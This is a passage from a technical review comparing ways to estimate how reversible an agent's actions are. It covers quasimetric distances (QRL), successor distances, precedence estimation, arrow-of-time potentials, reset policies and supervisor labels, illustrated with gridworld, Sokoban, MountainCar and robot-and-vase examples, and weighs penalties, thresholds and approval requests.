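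When an action has several possible outcomes, its score can depend heavily on whether we cap the distances before or after averaging them. For example, an action might usually leave the robot one step from where it was, but have a 1% chance of breaking the vase.

| How to combine the outcomes | Score, in steps |
|---|---|
| Take the best case | 1 |
| Average γ^distance with γ = 0.9, then convert back to steps | 1.1 |
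| Cap each distance at 100, then average | 2 |
| Average the distances, then cap at 100 | 100 |
| Average the distances with no cap, or take the worst case | ∞ |

If an action has any chance of causing permanent loss, the average of its raw distances is infinite. A one-in-a-billion risk of breakage therefore scores the same as certain breakage, even if the average is capped afterwards. Almost anything a robot does in a furnished room carries some such risk, so almost every action would get the maximum score.

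Averaging γ^distance, as R does, has the opposite fault, because the 1% risk of losing the vase forever adds only a tenth of a step to the score. Capping each distance before averaging is easier to control, because the cap sets how many steps of delay count as much as a permanent loss. With a cap of 10,000 instead of 100, the same action would score about 101.

Canonaco and colleagues use planning models without probabilities, so they report the least and the most effort that recovery can take instead of an average. Both figures are for whichever outcome of the action is hardest to undo. For the order, the least effort is 12. The most has no limit, because adding the item to the cart can fail any number of times, and the agent has to search again after each failure. If adding the item failed 10% of the time, the average effort to recover from a shipped order would be only 12.2, so the worst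 case would greatly overstate how hard the order is to undo.

### Who has to undo it?

How hard an action is to undo depends on what the agent undoing it is able to do. Grinsztajn and colleagues define their measure both for the best possible policy and for a fixed policy, such as the agent's current one. An agent that hasn't learned to go around a box can't undo the Sokoban push, even though a 17-move way back exists.

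Eysenbach and colleagues score each action by the agent's current ability to undo it, using the value function of a reset policy trained to restore the environment. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this value is the probability that the reset will succeed. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more states, so actions that scored badly early in training become acceptable later. This makes sense for a robot that has to reset its environment between practice runs, but a safety limit based on this score loosens as the agent becomes more capable.

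A score based on the best possible policy has a similar weakness if the agent gains new tools. Once a robot has glue and can mend china, the return distance for breaking a vase becomes finite. The owner, who can't mend china, still has a broken vase unless the robot repairs it.

An action can be easy for the agent to undo but hard for a person, or the reverse. Suppose a strong robot slides a heavy cabinet in front of a door. The robot can undo this with one push, but a frail resident can't undo it at all. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the reverse, in which a robot arm pushes an object off a table. The arm can't reach the floor, but a person can easily pick the object up.

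In a model with both an agent and a person, the next state depends on what both do, so an action has at least three return distances: one for the agent alone, one for the person alone and one for the two working together. For the cabinet, the agent's distance is short and the person's is infinite, while the reverse is true for the fallen object. If the score is meant to let people correct an agent's mistakes, it should use the person's distance, because they may have switched the agent off or may not trust it to do the repair.

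Some of the machinery for estimating a person's distance already exists. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains assistants to increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning how strongly the person's actions determine what happens later. The method uses contrastive learning and draws future states with the same random stopping rule as the successor distance. One network scores how well a future state fits the present state and the actions of both the robot and the person. A second network does the same without the person's action. The difference between their scores estimates, up to a constant,

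log [ P(future state | state, robot's action, person's action) / P(future state | state, robot's action) ].

This is zero on average if the person's choice makes no difference, and it grows as the choice matters more. The assistant receives it as a reward. In one kitchen of the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, teams with this assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for teams whose assistant acted at random. The partner was a simulated player trained by imitation, and the experiments involved no real people.

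A designer could adapt this approach by training a successor distance on a person's behavior and measuring the distance back to the state before the agent acted. But someone who has never had a reason to move the cabinet would look unable to move it. The paper's main theorem, which links empowerment to how well people achieve their own goals, also assumes that every state stays reachable, so it doesn't cover permanent loss. And people don't always want to keep their options open. The paper gives the example of a family that has a child and then has fewer choices of where to go on vacation.

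*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models and trains an assistant on existing human text. The assistant fills in text that another model can easily predict and leaves the important decisions to the person. This measures the person's choice over what to write next, so it gives little information about whether the person could undo something the assistant had done.

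The score must also specify which person it measures. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help one user in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. They used two training objectives and four levels of assistant ability, with 100 layouts for each level. The bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and ability. The 96% came from an assistant that tried to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three time steps. The 27% came from an assistant with the same abilities that maximized the user's empowerment.

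Each freeze wears off after three steps, so a limit on return distance would probably permit every freeze, even if the assistant kept the bystander frozen most of the time. Yang and colleagues argue more generally that measures based on reachability miss cases where a state stays accessible but the bystander's own actions no longer determine whether it is reached. A distance computed for the bystander alone would detect some of these cases, but not repeated short interruptions.

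The percentages are easy to misread because Yang and colleagues compared each assistant with one that acted at random. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so leaving it there counts as a loss of control, even though the trained assistant had taken nothing away.

### Penalize, block or ask

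The agent's training or control system can use the finished score in three ways. One is to weight it and subtract it from the task reward as a *soft penalty*. The agent can then still take an action that is hard to undo, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, if the reward is large enough. Grinsztajn and colleagues use a version that penalizes an action only when it is harder to reverse than a set threshold, so the agent isn't penalized for every step it walks.

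A finite penalty can still work as a ban. Xie and colleagues replace the reward in irreversible states with a constant lower than any reward the task can give, so an action that leads to such a state always scores lower than one that doesn't. They assume that the best way to do the task never involves an irreversible state, but some tasks require one, such as making an omelette, which involves breaking eggs.

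A *hard threshold* blocks the action outright. Grinsztajn and colleagues keep drawing actions from the agent's policy until one is reversible enough, while Eysenbach and colleagues hand control to the reset policy. In a toy grid world, Eysenbach and colleagues found that raising the required value from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. They also trained several copies of the value network, so a designer can block an action when all the copies reject it, when their average falls below the threshold, or when any one copy rejects it. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that a threshold that is too lax misses irreversible actions, while one that is too strict can stop the agent from learning its task.

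The size of learned distances for impossible returns is arbitrary, and this affects a threshold less than a soft penalty. A threshold of 50 would catch a typical pair of unconnected web pages under either version of the Interval Quasimetric Embedding, but a soft penalty would be about 30% larger under one version than the other. However, an error near the threshold can turn a permitted action into a forbidden one, while the same error would change a soft penalty only slightly.

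The third use is a *request for approval*. Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should act freely when it can guarantee an easy recovery and ask a person otherwise. The shopping agent could add an item to the cart without asking, since the distance back is never more than 1, but would need permission to place the order. *Can You Undo It?* describes a similar gate that by default requests approval for three of its five classes. A person can also consider what the distance leaves out, such as whether the eggs are for an omelette and who would have to clean up.

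Asking a person about each flagged action takes up their time. If an agent takes a million harmless steps and the score wrongly flags 1% of them, someone has to answer 10,000 questions. Xie and colleagues' agent asked for help far less often, about 100 times in three million training steps on robot manipulation tasks, but it asks after it has got stuck. Help at that point works if a person can fix the problem, for example by picking up a fallen object, but not if the agent has broken a vase.

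## How accurately do learned distances pick out steps that are hard to reverse?

A penalty, a threshold and a request for approval all depend on a return distance that is close to the true one. A direct test would be to train a network on recordings from an environment small enough to compute every true distance, then compare the learned d(s′, s) with the true one for every possible step. The main experiments on learned quasimetrics don't do this. Most of them measure how often an agent reaches its goals, and the one that measures errors in the distances averages them over pairs of states in general, without separately reporting the error for the trip back after a single step.

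### A car in a valley

Wang and colleagues tested QRL on MountainCar, a standard toy problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A state is the car's position and velocity. The researchers rounded each to one of 160 values, which gives 25,600 states, few enough to compute the exact distances. The training data contained 199,888 steps from 1,019 episodes in which the car took random actions.

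MountainCar would be a good test of return distance. One step moves the car only slightly, but returning to the same position and velocity usually takes many steps, because the car has to swing away and come back. Wang and colleagues instead compared maps of the learned distance from every state to a chosen goal with maps of the true distance. They judged that only QRL recovered the true structure, while the maps from contrastive learning mostly resembled the random driver's travel times. But they gave no error figures for the distances, and a color map can't show whether a particular return takes 20 steps or 40.

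Their scores measure control, meaning how quickly an agent that follows the learned distances reaches a goal within 200 steps. Exact distances score 100.

| Source of the distances | Goal: top of the hill | Goals: nine other states |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL's objective with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
| Q-learning with a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Contrastive learning with a quasimetric network | 83.9 | 72.3 |
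| Exact shortest paths through the recorded steps only | 69.2 | 75.9 |

When the only goal is the top of the hill, a symmetric distance does as well as QRL, even though it must be wrong in at least one direction for many pairs of states. Their scores differ only when the agent also has to reach other states. Q-learning, a common form of temporal-difference learning, ties with QRL in both columns, although Wang and colleagues found that its maps missed finer details. Methods can therefore get nearly identical control scores even when their learned distances differ.

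### Why reaching goals is an easier test

An agent heading for a goal compares distances to that one goal, so an error that raises them all equally doesn't change its choices. A return score measures the distance back to the state the agent has just left, so its goal changes at every step.

In the example of the robot with the vase, suppose a network adds ten steps to the distance from every other state to Corridor and gets all other distances right. The distances still obey the triangle inequality, and a robot heading for Corridor still takes the shortest route. But the walk from Corridor to Ledge now has a return distance of 11, while the drop from Ledge to Floor still has a return distance of 4. A penalty based on these distances would be larger for the walk than for the drop, even though the drop is harder to undo, and no goal-reaching test would reveal the mistake.

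Most of the evidence for newer methods comes from goal-reaching tasks. Myers and colleagues tested the successor distance on AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze. In the two tasks with the largest maze, their one-step method reached 68% and 75% of goals, compared with 53% and 52% for QRL. The finite-time method of Yamada and colleagues had a higher success rate than QRL on much of OGBench, a collection of simulated goal-reaching tasks. Good distances probably help both with reaching goals and with recognizing steps that are hard to reverse, but a maze whose corridors the robot can walk in either direction doesn't test whether its network can detect a permanent loss.

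### Tests against known distances

Steccanella and colleagues did measure the distances themselves. They built a set of environments with known minimum action distances and trained each method on recordings of random behavior. There were 100 trips for each grid world and 1,000 for each of two mazes in which the agent pushes a ball around. Two of the grid worlds are strongly asymmetric:

- In CliffWalking, an agent that steps off a cliff lands back at the start. In the standard layout, a fall near the far end takes one step, and walking back to the edge takes 11.
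- In KeyDoorGridWorld, an agent picks up a key by walking over it and can never put it down again. Picking up the key is permanent, like breaking the vase.

Learned and true distances were compared in three ways. The Spearman correlation measures how well the network ranks pairs of states by distance, and the Pearson correlation measures how close the learned distances come to rising in a straight line with the true ones. The third measure is the variation in the ratio of learned to true distance, which is zero if the network is wrong by the same factor everywhere. A designer who only wants to rank actions needs a high Spearman correlation, but one who wants a penalty measured in steps also needs the ratio to be steady.

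Steccanella and colleagues' two methods, MadDist and its temporal-difference variant, did better than QRL and a symmetric method in every environment. The symmetric method did badly in the cliff and key worlds, as expected. QRL did badly in the mazes, and Steccanella and colleagues suggest that this is because it learns only from single steps and ignores the step counts of longer trips. Their settings may also have contributed, because they used the version of QRL's φ that Wang and colleagues designed for 50-step tasks. In that version, the push that spreads states apart falls to half its full strength at a distance of 15 and to about 3% at 50. They chose it because it worked better overall, but it puts little pressure on the network to get long distances right.

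This is the best evidence that a network can learn directed distances accurately, but it leaves out the most important case. Once the agent has the key, the true distance back to any state without it is infinite, which is the case for roughly a quarter of all ordered pairs of states in KeyDoorGridWorld. The Spearman correlation uses only the order of the distances, so it could count those pairs as tied for the longest. The Pearson correlation and the ratio can't take an infinite value, so an evaluation has to exclude those pairs or replace infinity with a chosen number. Depending on that choice, a network could score high by learning distances between positions in the grid, without assigning a suitably large distance to returning to a keyless state.

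The averages can also hide errors on the few steps that are permanent. An agent in a grid can step onto the key from at most four neighboring cells, so at most four steps in the whole environment are permanent. To flag those steps, a designer would need to know the error rate on them and how many ordinary steps the same threshold flags by mistake.

### Fewer irreversible errors?

The result that sounds closest to such a count comes from Hossain and Roy (2025), in *QPRL*, short for Quasi-Potential Reinforcement Learning. They report about four times fewer "irreversible constraint violations" than with existing methods. Their method splits the cost of getting from s to g into two learned parts:

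d(s, g) = Φ(g) − Φ(s) + Ψ(s → g).

The *potential* Φ works like height, adding to the distance on the way up and subtracting the same amount on the way down. The *residual* Ψ covers effort that the agent doesn't get back, such as work against friction. On a round trip the potentials cancel, so the total distance is the sum of the residuals for the two directions.

For the robot's ledge, where the drop costs 1 and the climb costs 4, one possible split gives Ledge a potential 1.5 higher than Floor and sets the residual to 2.5 in both directions. The drop then costs −1.5 + 2.5 = 1 and the climb costs 1.5 + 2.5 = 4. But zero potential everywhere, with residuals of 1 and 4, fits equally well. The training objective on Hossain and Roy's conference poster compares only the total with the recorded costs, so the data alone don't determine the split. A designer therefore shouldn't read Ψ on its own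 as a score for irreversibility.

The safety check applies to the potential. It requires that

E[Φ(s′)] ≤ Φ(s) + ε,

where the average is over the possible next states and the user sets the allowance ε. Training penalizes the policy when a predicted next state breaks this limit. Hossain and Roy call it a Lyapunov constraint, after a tool from control theory that engineers use to show that a system stays stable. The allowance applies to each step separately, so over 100 steps the potential could rise by as much as 100ε.

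At the ledge, the check can allow the fall but discourage the climb back. With the first split, the drop lowers the potential by 1.5 and passes for any ε, while the climb raises the potential by 1.5 and fails if ε is smaller than that. With the second split, both would pass. The objective fits the residual to the cost of the forward trip, which is small for a drop, although Hossain and Roy's lay summary describes the residual as an extra penalty for steps like dropping off a ledge. Unless the recorded costs already include a charge for irreversible steps, it's hard to see how the network would learn about them.

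Hossain and Roy report a fourfold reduction in violations, but the abstract, lay summary and poster don't define a violation or give any counts. The result is directly relevant if a violation means that the agent entered a state it could never leave. If it means that the potential rose by more than ε, the result mainly shows that a method trained to respect a limit breaks it less often than methods trained without one. Under either definition, the count wouldn't measure how accurate a return distance is, because it depends on the policy as well as the network.

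The other results on the poster are about reaching goals. In a grid where moving up costs 2, moving down costs 0.5 and moving sideways costs 1, the new method succeeded 92.5% of the time and QRL 87.3%. Every move in that grid can be reversed at a finite cost, so it tests uneven effort but not permanence. The poster's two tables also give conflicting results for MountainCar. In one, the new method beats QRL by 12.8 points. In the other, which compares versions with symmetric and asymmetric costs, QRL is slightly ahead in both versions.

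*QuasiNav* (2024), an earlier method for outdoor robots, combined a quasimetric with limits on what the robot may do, and accounted for slope and surface friction. In tests that included real terrain, it used up to 13.6% less energy than the methods it was compared with. This saving comes from choosing better routes forward and doesn't measure how accurately the robot predicts the difficulty of going back.

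### When nobody recorded the way back

Because these methods learn distances from recordings, they can make a reversible action look irreversible when the recordings contain no return. For example, the drop off the ledge looks irreversible if no recorded robot tried to climb back.

A second experiment by Myers and colleagues shows how closely a learned direction can depend on the recordings used for training. They collected four kinds of trips across a flat two-dimensional space, each kind running in one direction only. An agent using their distance reached about 80% of randomly chosen goals, many of which required joining parts of different trips, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. The planned routes also ran in the same direction as the recorded ones. Myers and colleagues count this as a success because the network had learned the "arrow of time" in its data. But a network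 trained on these recordings would learn the same direction whether the agent was unable to turn round or had simply never done so.

Recordings of an agent can lack a return to an earlier state even when one is possible. Suppose the only way back begins with an action that the agent takes on 1% of its visits to a state. After 100 visits, there is still a 37% chance that the recordings contain no return. After 500 visits, the chance is below 1%. Recordings of an agent that behaves sensibly may miss more returns than those of a random agent, because a sensible agent has little reason to undo its own work.

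Even a recorded return can come out too long if it is rare. QRL's practical version limits the average squared overshoot across all recorded steps to ε², and Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.25 (this ε is unrelated to the one in the safety check). If a return step makes up a fraction f of the recordings, and no other step overshoots, its own overshoot can be as large as

ε / √f.

For a step that makes up one in 10,000 of the recorded steps, the overshoot could reach 0.25 × 100 = 25, so a return that really takes one step could get a distance of 26 without breaking the limit. For a step that appears only once in the MountainCar data, the overshoot could reach about 112. These are the largest values the limit allows, and training would normally spread the overshoot over many steps. Still, the limit allows the most overshoot on steps the recorded agent seldom took, and these often include returns.

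Networks can fill some gaps in the recorded data by generalizing from similar states. In MountainCar, exact shortest paths through the recorded steps scored 75.9 on the nine goals, well below QRL's 85.6. An exact planner can't use a step that wasn't recorded, but QRL's network could estimate the result of such a step from nearby positions and velocities in the data. This works when the effects of actions vary smoothly between similar states. It could fail in Sokoban, where pushing a box one square further may trap it in a corner permanently. A network trained on hundreds of similar pushes that were undone might treat this one as reversible too.

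Steccanella and colleagues found that their distances in CliffWalking became more accurate as they added trips. Deliberate experiments would help more than extra data. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent should test pairs of states that look close but have no recorded short path between them. For irreversibility, it is more useful to attempt returns that look very long and that nobody has tried. This is reasonable in a simulator, but less so in somebody's home, where the test could mean breaking a vase.

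### When the way back depends on luck

The second error makes actions look easier to undo than they are. Suppose a robot drops a ring onto the grating of a drain and tries to pick it up with a hook. Each attempt takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.05. Otherwise the ring stays where it was. If the data include a successful attempt, a method that assumes determinism gives a return distance of 1, although the expected number of steps is 1/0.05 = 20.

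The successor distance comes from the reachability R. With p = 0.05 and γ = 0.99,

R = pγ / (1 − (1 − p)γ) = 0.0495 / 0.0595 ≈ 0.832.

The distance in steps is log(1/0.832) / log(1/0.99), or about 18. This is slightly shorter than the expected time because discounting gives less weight to long runs of bad luck.

If a failed attempt instead knocks the ring down the drain for good, the robot gets only one try, so R is just pγ = 0.0495 and the successor distance is about 299. The expected time is infinite because 95% of the time the ring never comes back, but the deterministic reading is still 1.

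| A failed attempt | Deterministic reading | Expected steps | Successor distance, γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves the ring where it was | 1 | 20 | 11 | 18 | 20 |
| sends it down the drain | 1 | ∞ | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |

With γ at 0.99, a threshold of 50 steps would let the robot risk the first kind of drop but not the second. With γ at 0.9, the same threshold would let it risk both. A method that assumes determinism would let it risk both at any threshold above 1 step.

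Unlike the coverage error, this error gets worse with more data, because a single recorded success caps the distance at 1. The recordings are more likely than not to contain a success after 14 attempts, and the chance reaches 95% after 59. QRL enforces its limit only on average, which may sometimes hide the problem, since the learned distance for a success that is rare in the recordings can be longer than one step. But the extra distance reflects how often the recorded agent tried, as well as the odds of succeeding.

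Goal-reaching tests can detect some of this. Myers and colleagues attribute part of their method's advantage over QRL in the navigation test to randomness in the environment, which their distance allows for. OGBench includes mazes with teleporters that send the agent to a random exit, where a planner that assumes determinism would count on the most convenient exit. A low success rate in these mazes would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't separate errors about the teleporters from other causes of failure.

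Tests against known distances can also miss the error, because the "true" distance may ignore luck too. In one of the grid worlds that Steccanella and colleagues built, a random move replaces the agent's chosen move half the time, but they still score the network against the minimum number of moves. This does little harm in an open grid, where the randomness roughly doubles the length of every long trip and leaves the order much the same. They acknowledge that a measure based on expected time is better when some transitions are very unlikely. If the drain example were scored by minimum moves, a network would have to estimate that the ring is one step from the robot's hand to get a perfect score.

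## Do simpler signals learned from the order of events do the same job?

A designer who only wants to catch actions that can't be undone may not need to estimate the number of steps back. The order of events is a simpler clue. In recordings of a household, a vase is almost never broken first and whole later, but a robot is sometimes in the corridor before it is on the ledge and sometimes after.

### Guessing which observation came first

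Grinsztajn and colleagues turn this clue into a method, *precedence estimation*:

1. Pick two observations from the same recording, at most w steps apart.
2. Shuffle them.
3. Train a network to give the probability that the first one shown came earlier.

The timestamps serve as labels, so the network needs no human labeling, rewards or actions. If one observation almost certainly comes before the other, the method treats a step from the first to the second as irreversible. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) gives the example of two objects that fall from table height. A glass is always at table height before it is in pieces on the floor, so the probability that table height comes first is 1. A rubber ball bounces back up, so either position may come first and the probability is ½.

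To score an action a that leads from s to s′, the method asks how often s comes after s′. The *empirical reversibility* φ̄_π(s, a) is the probability of that order in recordings of policy π that contain both states, averaged over the possible outcomes s′. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that

φ̄_π(s, a) ≥ ½ · φ_π(s, a),

where φ_π(s, a) is the true probability that an agent following π ever gets back to s.

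To see where the half comes from, suppose a robot breaks a vase on each of 100 trips, and on one of them a passer-by mends it. On the other 99 trips, the whole vase comes first. On the trip with the repair, the order is whole, broken, whole, so a randomly chosen pair of one whole and one broken state has the broken vase first half the time. Averaged over all 100 trips, the probability that the broken vase comes first is 0.005, half the 1% chance of a return.

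The score gives only an upper bound on how often this policy gets back. A score of 0.05 means it gets back at most 10% of the time, but a high score doesn't guarantee that it gets back often. Suppose a robot starts most trips on the floor, climbs to the ledge on one trip in ten, and hardly ever drops down again. In recordings that contain both places, the floor nearly always comes first, so dropping off the ledge gets a score close to 1. But after a drop, the robot gets back up only one time in ten, just as it does from any other start on the floor.

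Permanent losses are easier to detect. If there is no way back from s′ to s, then s never follows s′ and the score is exactly 0, so an accurate network with enough data would flag every such loss. It would also flag many harmless steps, because the score may also be low when the recorded agent could have gone back but didn't.

A second result from Grinsztajn and colleagues covers all policies. If the recorded policy takes every action in every state with probability above ρ, then an action that some policy can reverse in K steps scores at least ρ^K/2, so a lower score means that no policy can reverse it in K steps. This minimum shrinks quickly as K grows. For the Sokoban push that takes 17 moves to undo, it is below one in ten billion if the player chooses evenly among four moves. No realistic amount of data would let a network measure a probability that small. In practice, the method relies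 on the agent's policy being somewhat random and changing as it learns.

The score also contains little information about how long a return takes. If an agent moves back and forth between two states forever, and the method samples pairs from the whole recording, each state comes first half the time whether the way back takes one step or a thousand. The window w makes the score depend on the length of the return, but only crudely. If a player repeats the Sokoban push and its 17-move reversal over and over, a window of 10 steps gives the network only examples of the push in its forward order, so the push looks permanent. With a window of 17, both orders are equally common and the push looks perfectly reversible.

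### A pole, a lawn and 1,000 puzzles

Grinsztajn and colleagues use the score both as a penalty during training and as a filter that rejects actions. They tested the penalty on Cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to balance a pole. They removed the task's reward, so the agent received only penalties for steps that looked irreversible, and it still balanced the pole for the maximum of 200 steps.

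They then extended the limit to 50,000 steps and tested the filter on an agent that chose its actions at random. The filter had learned from random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average. Ferret reports that the random agent reached the full 50,000 steps when the filter rejected every action that scored below 0.4. Of two standard learning agents, DQN reached at most 1,152 steps and M-DQN at most 2,801.

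The results are impressive, but Cartpole suits the method unusually well. A pole that leans further is harder to bring upright, so avoiding steps that are hard to reverse is almost the same as doing the task. Cartpole also has only two actions, and the filter mostly has to identify which one moves the cart towards the side where the pole leans.

Turf is closer to a test of side effects. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal, and any grass it steps on turns brown, with no effect on the reward. An ordinary agent did not avoid the grass, while one with the penalty learned to keep to the stone path. Averaged over ten runs, the agent with the filter spoiled no grass at any point in training, although it learned more slowly. The filter was trained on recordings of a random agent, which had to walk on the grass for the network to learn that the damage lasts.

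Sokoban is the hardest of the tests, because only about 1% of actions are irreversible and many of the others take a long detour to undo. With the penalty, a standard agent called IMPALA consistently solved all 1,000 test levels and did visibly better than without it. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one irreversible move, such as pushing a box onto a target beside a wall, so the penalty evidently didn't stop the agent from making such moves when it needed to.

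Grinsztajn and colleagues also report that their estimates are highly accurate in Sokoban, and they illustrate this with the estimates from one episode. But a network that labeled every action reversible would be about 99% accurate. The share of irreversible pushes that the network detects and the number of false alarms would be much more informative.

### A potential that rises with time

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, compress the order of events even further. They give each state a single number h(s), the *potential*, and train a network to make it rise over time. One version of their objective is to maximize

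E[h(s′) − h(s)] − λ · E[(h(s′) − h(s))²],

where the averages are over recorded steps from s to s′. The first term rewards increases, and the second, with weight λ, keeps the changes small. The score for a step is the difference h(s′) − h(s), and the agent pays a penalty only when this is positive.

For two states on their own, if a fraction p of the recorded moves between them go forward, the best difference in potential is (2p − 1)/(2λ). This is zero when equal numbers of moves go each way and largest in size when all of them go the same way. The potential therefore measures how unevenly the recorded moves are split between the two directions.

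This worked well in a 7 × 7 grid world with vases. The potential stayed flat while a randomly moving agent walked around, but rose by roughly the same amount each time the agent broke a vase. Breaking a hundred vases therefore counts about a hundred times as much as breaking one, whereas both score the same under the unreachability measure 1 − R. In Sokoban, the potential rose sharply when the agent pushed a box against a wall.

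But the potential can't represent a journey that is costly in both directions. Over a round trip, the differences cancel:

[h(s′) − h(s)] + [h(s) − h(s′)] = 0.

The scores a potential gives to a walk and its return always add up to zero. If a ten-step walk scores 10, the ten-step walk back must score −10, even though the round trip takes 20 steps. At best, then, a potential captures the difference between the two directions, as the excess does, but not their total length.

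When Rahaman and colleagues added friction to the MountainCar environment, where a car moves in a valley, the learned potential roughly recovered the height of the hills and was highest when the car was at rest at the bottom. Without friction, the potential was almost constant, so by this measure nearly every step was fully reversible, even though undoing most steps takes many more.

Rahaman and colleagues point out that equal potentials don't guarantee a way back from one state to the other. If there are two similar vases, the state where only the left one is broken should have about the same potential as the state where only the right one is broken, but neither state can lead to the other.

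The potential also depends on whose behavior is recorded. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of someone who practices kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of this person at work, vases are broken first and whole later, so breaking one would lower the potential. Averaging over all possible policies would be ideal but isn't feasible, so they record a random agent, which is unlikely to repair pottery by accident. However, a random agent may never reach the interesting parts of a complex environment.

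Finally, they added a clock to the state, and the potential rose steadily with it, so every step looked slightly irreversible. This is strictly correct, because the clock never runs backwards. A distance network that takes the clock as input would have the same problem.

### Resets, labels and an undo button

Other methods get more direct evidence by attempting the return, asking someone, or checking whether the agent came back.

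The reset policy of Eysenbach and colleagues provides something close to a return distance, but only to the starting conditions. In a simulation where an arm pushes a puck, their agent eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many manual resets. In another, where a cheetah runs along a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and eventually earned a much higher reward.

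The evidence is good because the agent has tried to get back, but it is hard to collect. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach.

Xie and colleagues instead ask a supervisor to label whether a given state is irreversible, meaning that the agent can no longer get back to where it started. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so a binary search can find the point of no return in a 500-step recording with about nine labels. In a maze with trenches that the agent could enter but not leave, 3,260 labels were enough to cover 200,000 states.

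The labels teach the network where the agent gets stuck, but not how hard other states are to leave. Even the yes-or-no answers can be wrong away from the agent's usual route. In the maze, the trained network correctly marked the path to the goal as reversible but marked everything else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily leave. Xie and colleagues regard this as helpful because it keeps the agent on the path, but for measuring irreversibility, these are a large number of false alarms.

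They also compared their method with a reset policy and with precedence estimation. On two robot manipulation tasks, their agent needed 80 and 124 resets, far fewer than either alternative, but it also used about 1,000 and 2,100 labels, while the other two used none. Precedence estimation wasn't designed for this setting, so they had to add a rule for requesting help. The comparison therefore mainly shows that labels are valuable when resets are hard to provide.

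*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) argues that precedence estimation's network can overfit to the recorded agent's habits, that a fixed window misses returns that take longer, that one threshold for a whole environment is too crude, and that the method can't undo a damaging step. Its alternative keeps a table with an entry for each pair of state and action. The entry moves towards 1 if the agent is back in the same state within K steps and towards 0 otherwise, and the agent receives a penalty for actions with low entries. Separately, if a step turns out much worse than expected, a *rollback* returns the agent to its previous state.

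The first two criticisms apply to this table as well, because it also records the agent's own habits and has a fixed deadline. Their experiments are also discouraging for the reversibility estimate. They trained different combinations of the parts on CliffWalking and on Taxi, a small grid world in which illegal pick-ups and drop-offs cost points:

| Agent | CliffWalking: reward | CliffWalking: falls per episode | Taxi: reward | Taxi: illegal actions per episode |
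|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

Rollback accounts for the whole improvement, and the reversibility penalty on its own makes the agent slightly worse than having no penalty. This isn't surprising in Taxi, because an illegal drop-off changes nothing, so no measure of irreversibility would discourage it. In CliffWalking, where K was 2, a sensible agent heading for its goal doesn't turn back within two steps, so the penalty probably applied to progress as well as falls.

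Rollback can't replace measuring irreversibility either, because it requires a way to restore the previous state, which is possible in a simulator but not in a real living room. If a robot could restore any earlier state, it could undo breaking a vase and wouldn't need to measure irreversibility to protect it.

### The same recordings, different scores

A small example shows how a quasimetric differs from signals based on the order of events. Three rooms, A, B and C, are connected by one-way doors from A to B, B to C and C to A. Each step from one room to the next takes one move, and undoing it takes two. Each recording is one step long, and the three steps are recorded equally often.

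| Method | Result for the step from A to B |
|---|---|
| Precedence | A always comes first, so the step looks permanent |
| Potential | The three differences must add up to zero, so each is zero and the step looks fully reversible |
| QRL | The return distance is 2, which is correct |

QRL gets this right because the triangle inequality combines the step from B to C with the step from C to A, even though they come from separate recordings. Precedence has no rule for combining steps, and longer recordings help but don't provide one. For example, if each recording covers three rooms and starts in a random one, A comes before B in two thirds of recordings, and the same is true of B before C and C before A. Knowing the order of A and B and of B and C therefore doesn't determine the order of A and C.

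Precedence handles the mended vase better than QRL does. Its score of 0.005 correctly marks a return as unlikely, whereas QRL would treat the breakage as easy to undo because it ignores how unlikely the return is. A successor distance would also avoid this mistake.

The main differences between the methods are:

| Method | Data needed | Whose behavior the score reflects | What it grades | Joins separate recordings? |
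|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | Observations in order | The recorded agent's | Mostly whether a return happens within the window | No |
| Potential | Observations in order, ideally from random behavior | The recorded agent's | How many one-way changes have happened | Partly, since differences add up along a path |
| Reset policy | Practice at resetting, with a reward for success | The current reset policy's | How well a return to the start would go | Yes |
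| Labels | Answers from a supervisor | Nobody's, if the labels are right | Nothing beyond yes or no | No |
| Return within K steps | Repeated visits to the same states | The current agent's | The chance of returning by the deadline | No |
| QRL | Recorded steps with broad coverage | The best route through the recorded steps | The number of steps back | Yes |

Chowdhury and colleagues prove a version of the last row for a quasimetric whose values can't exceed a cap C. If the quasimetric satisfies every limit exactly, QRL's objective yields the length of the shortest path through the recorded steps, or C if that path is longer than C or doesn't exist. This distance depends on whether the recorded agent ever took each step, but not on how often. It therefore depends much less on the agent's habits than precedence estimation does, where frequencies determine the score.

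A distance can be a quasimetric and still depend on the agent's policy. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) uses a successor distance defined for the agent's current policy and proves that it obeys the triangle inequality.

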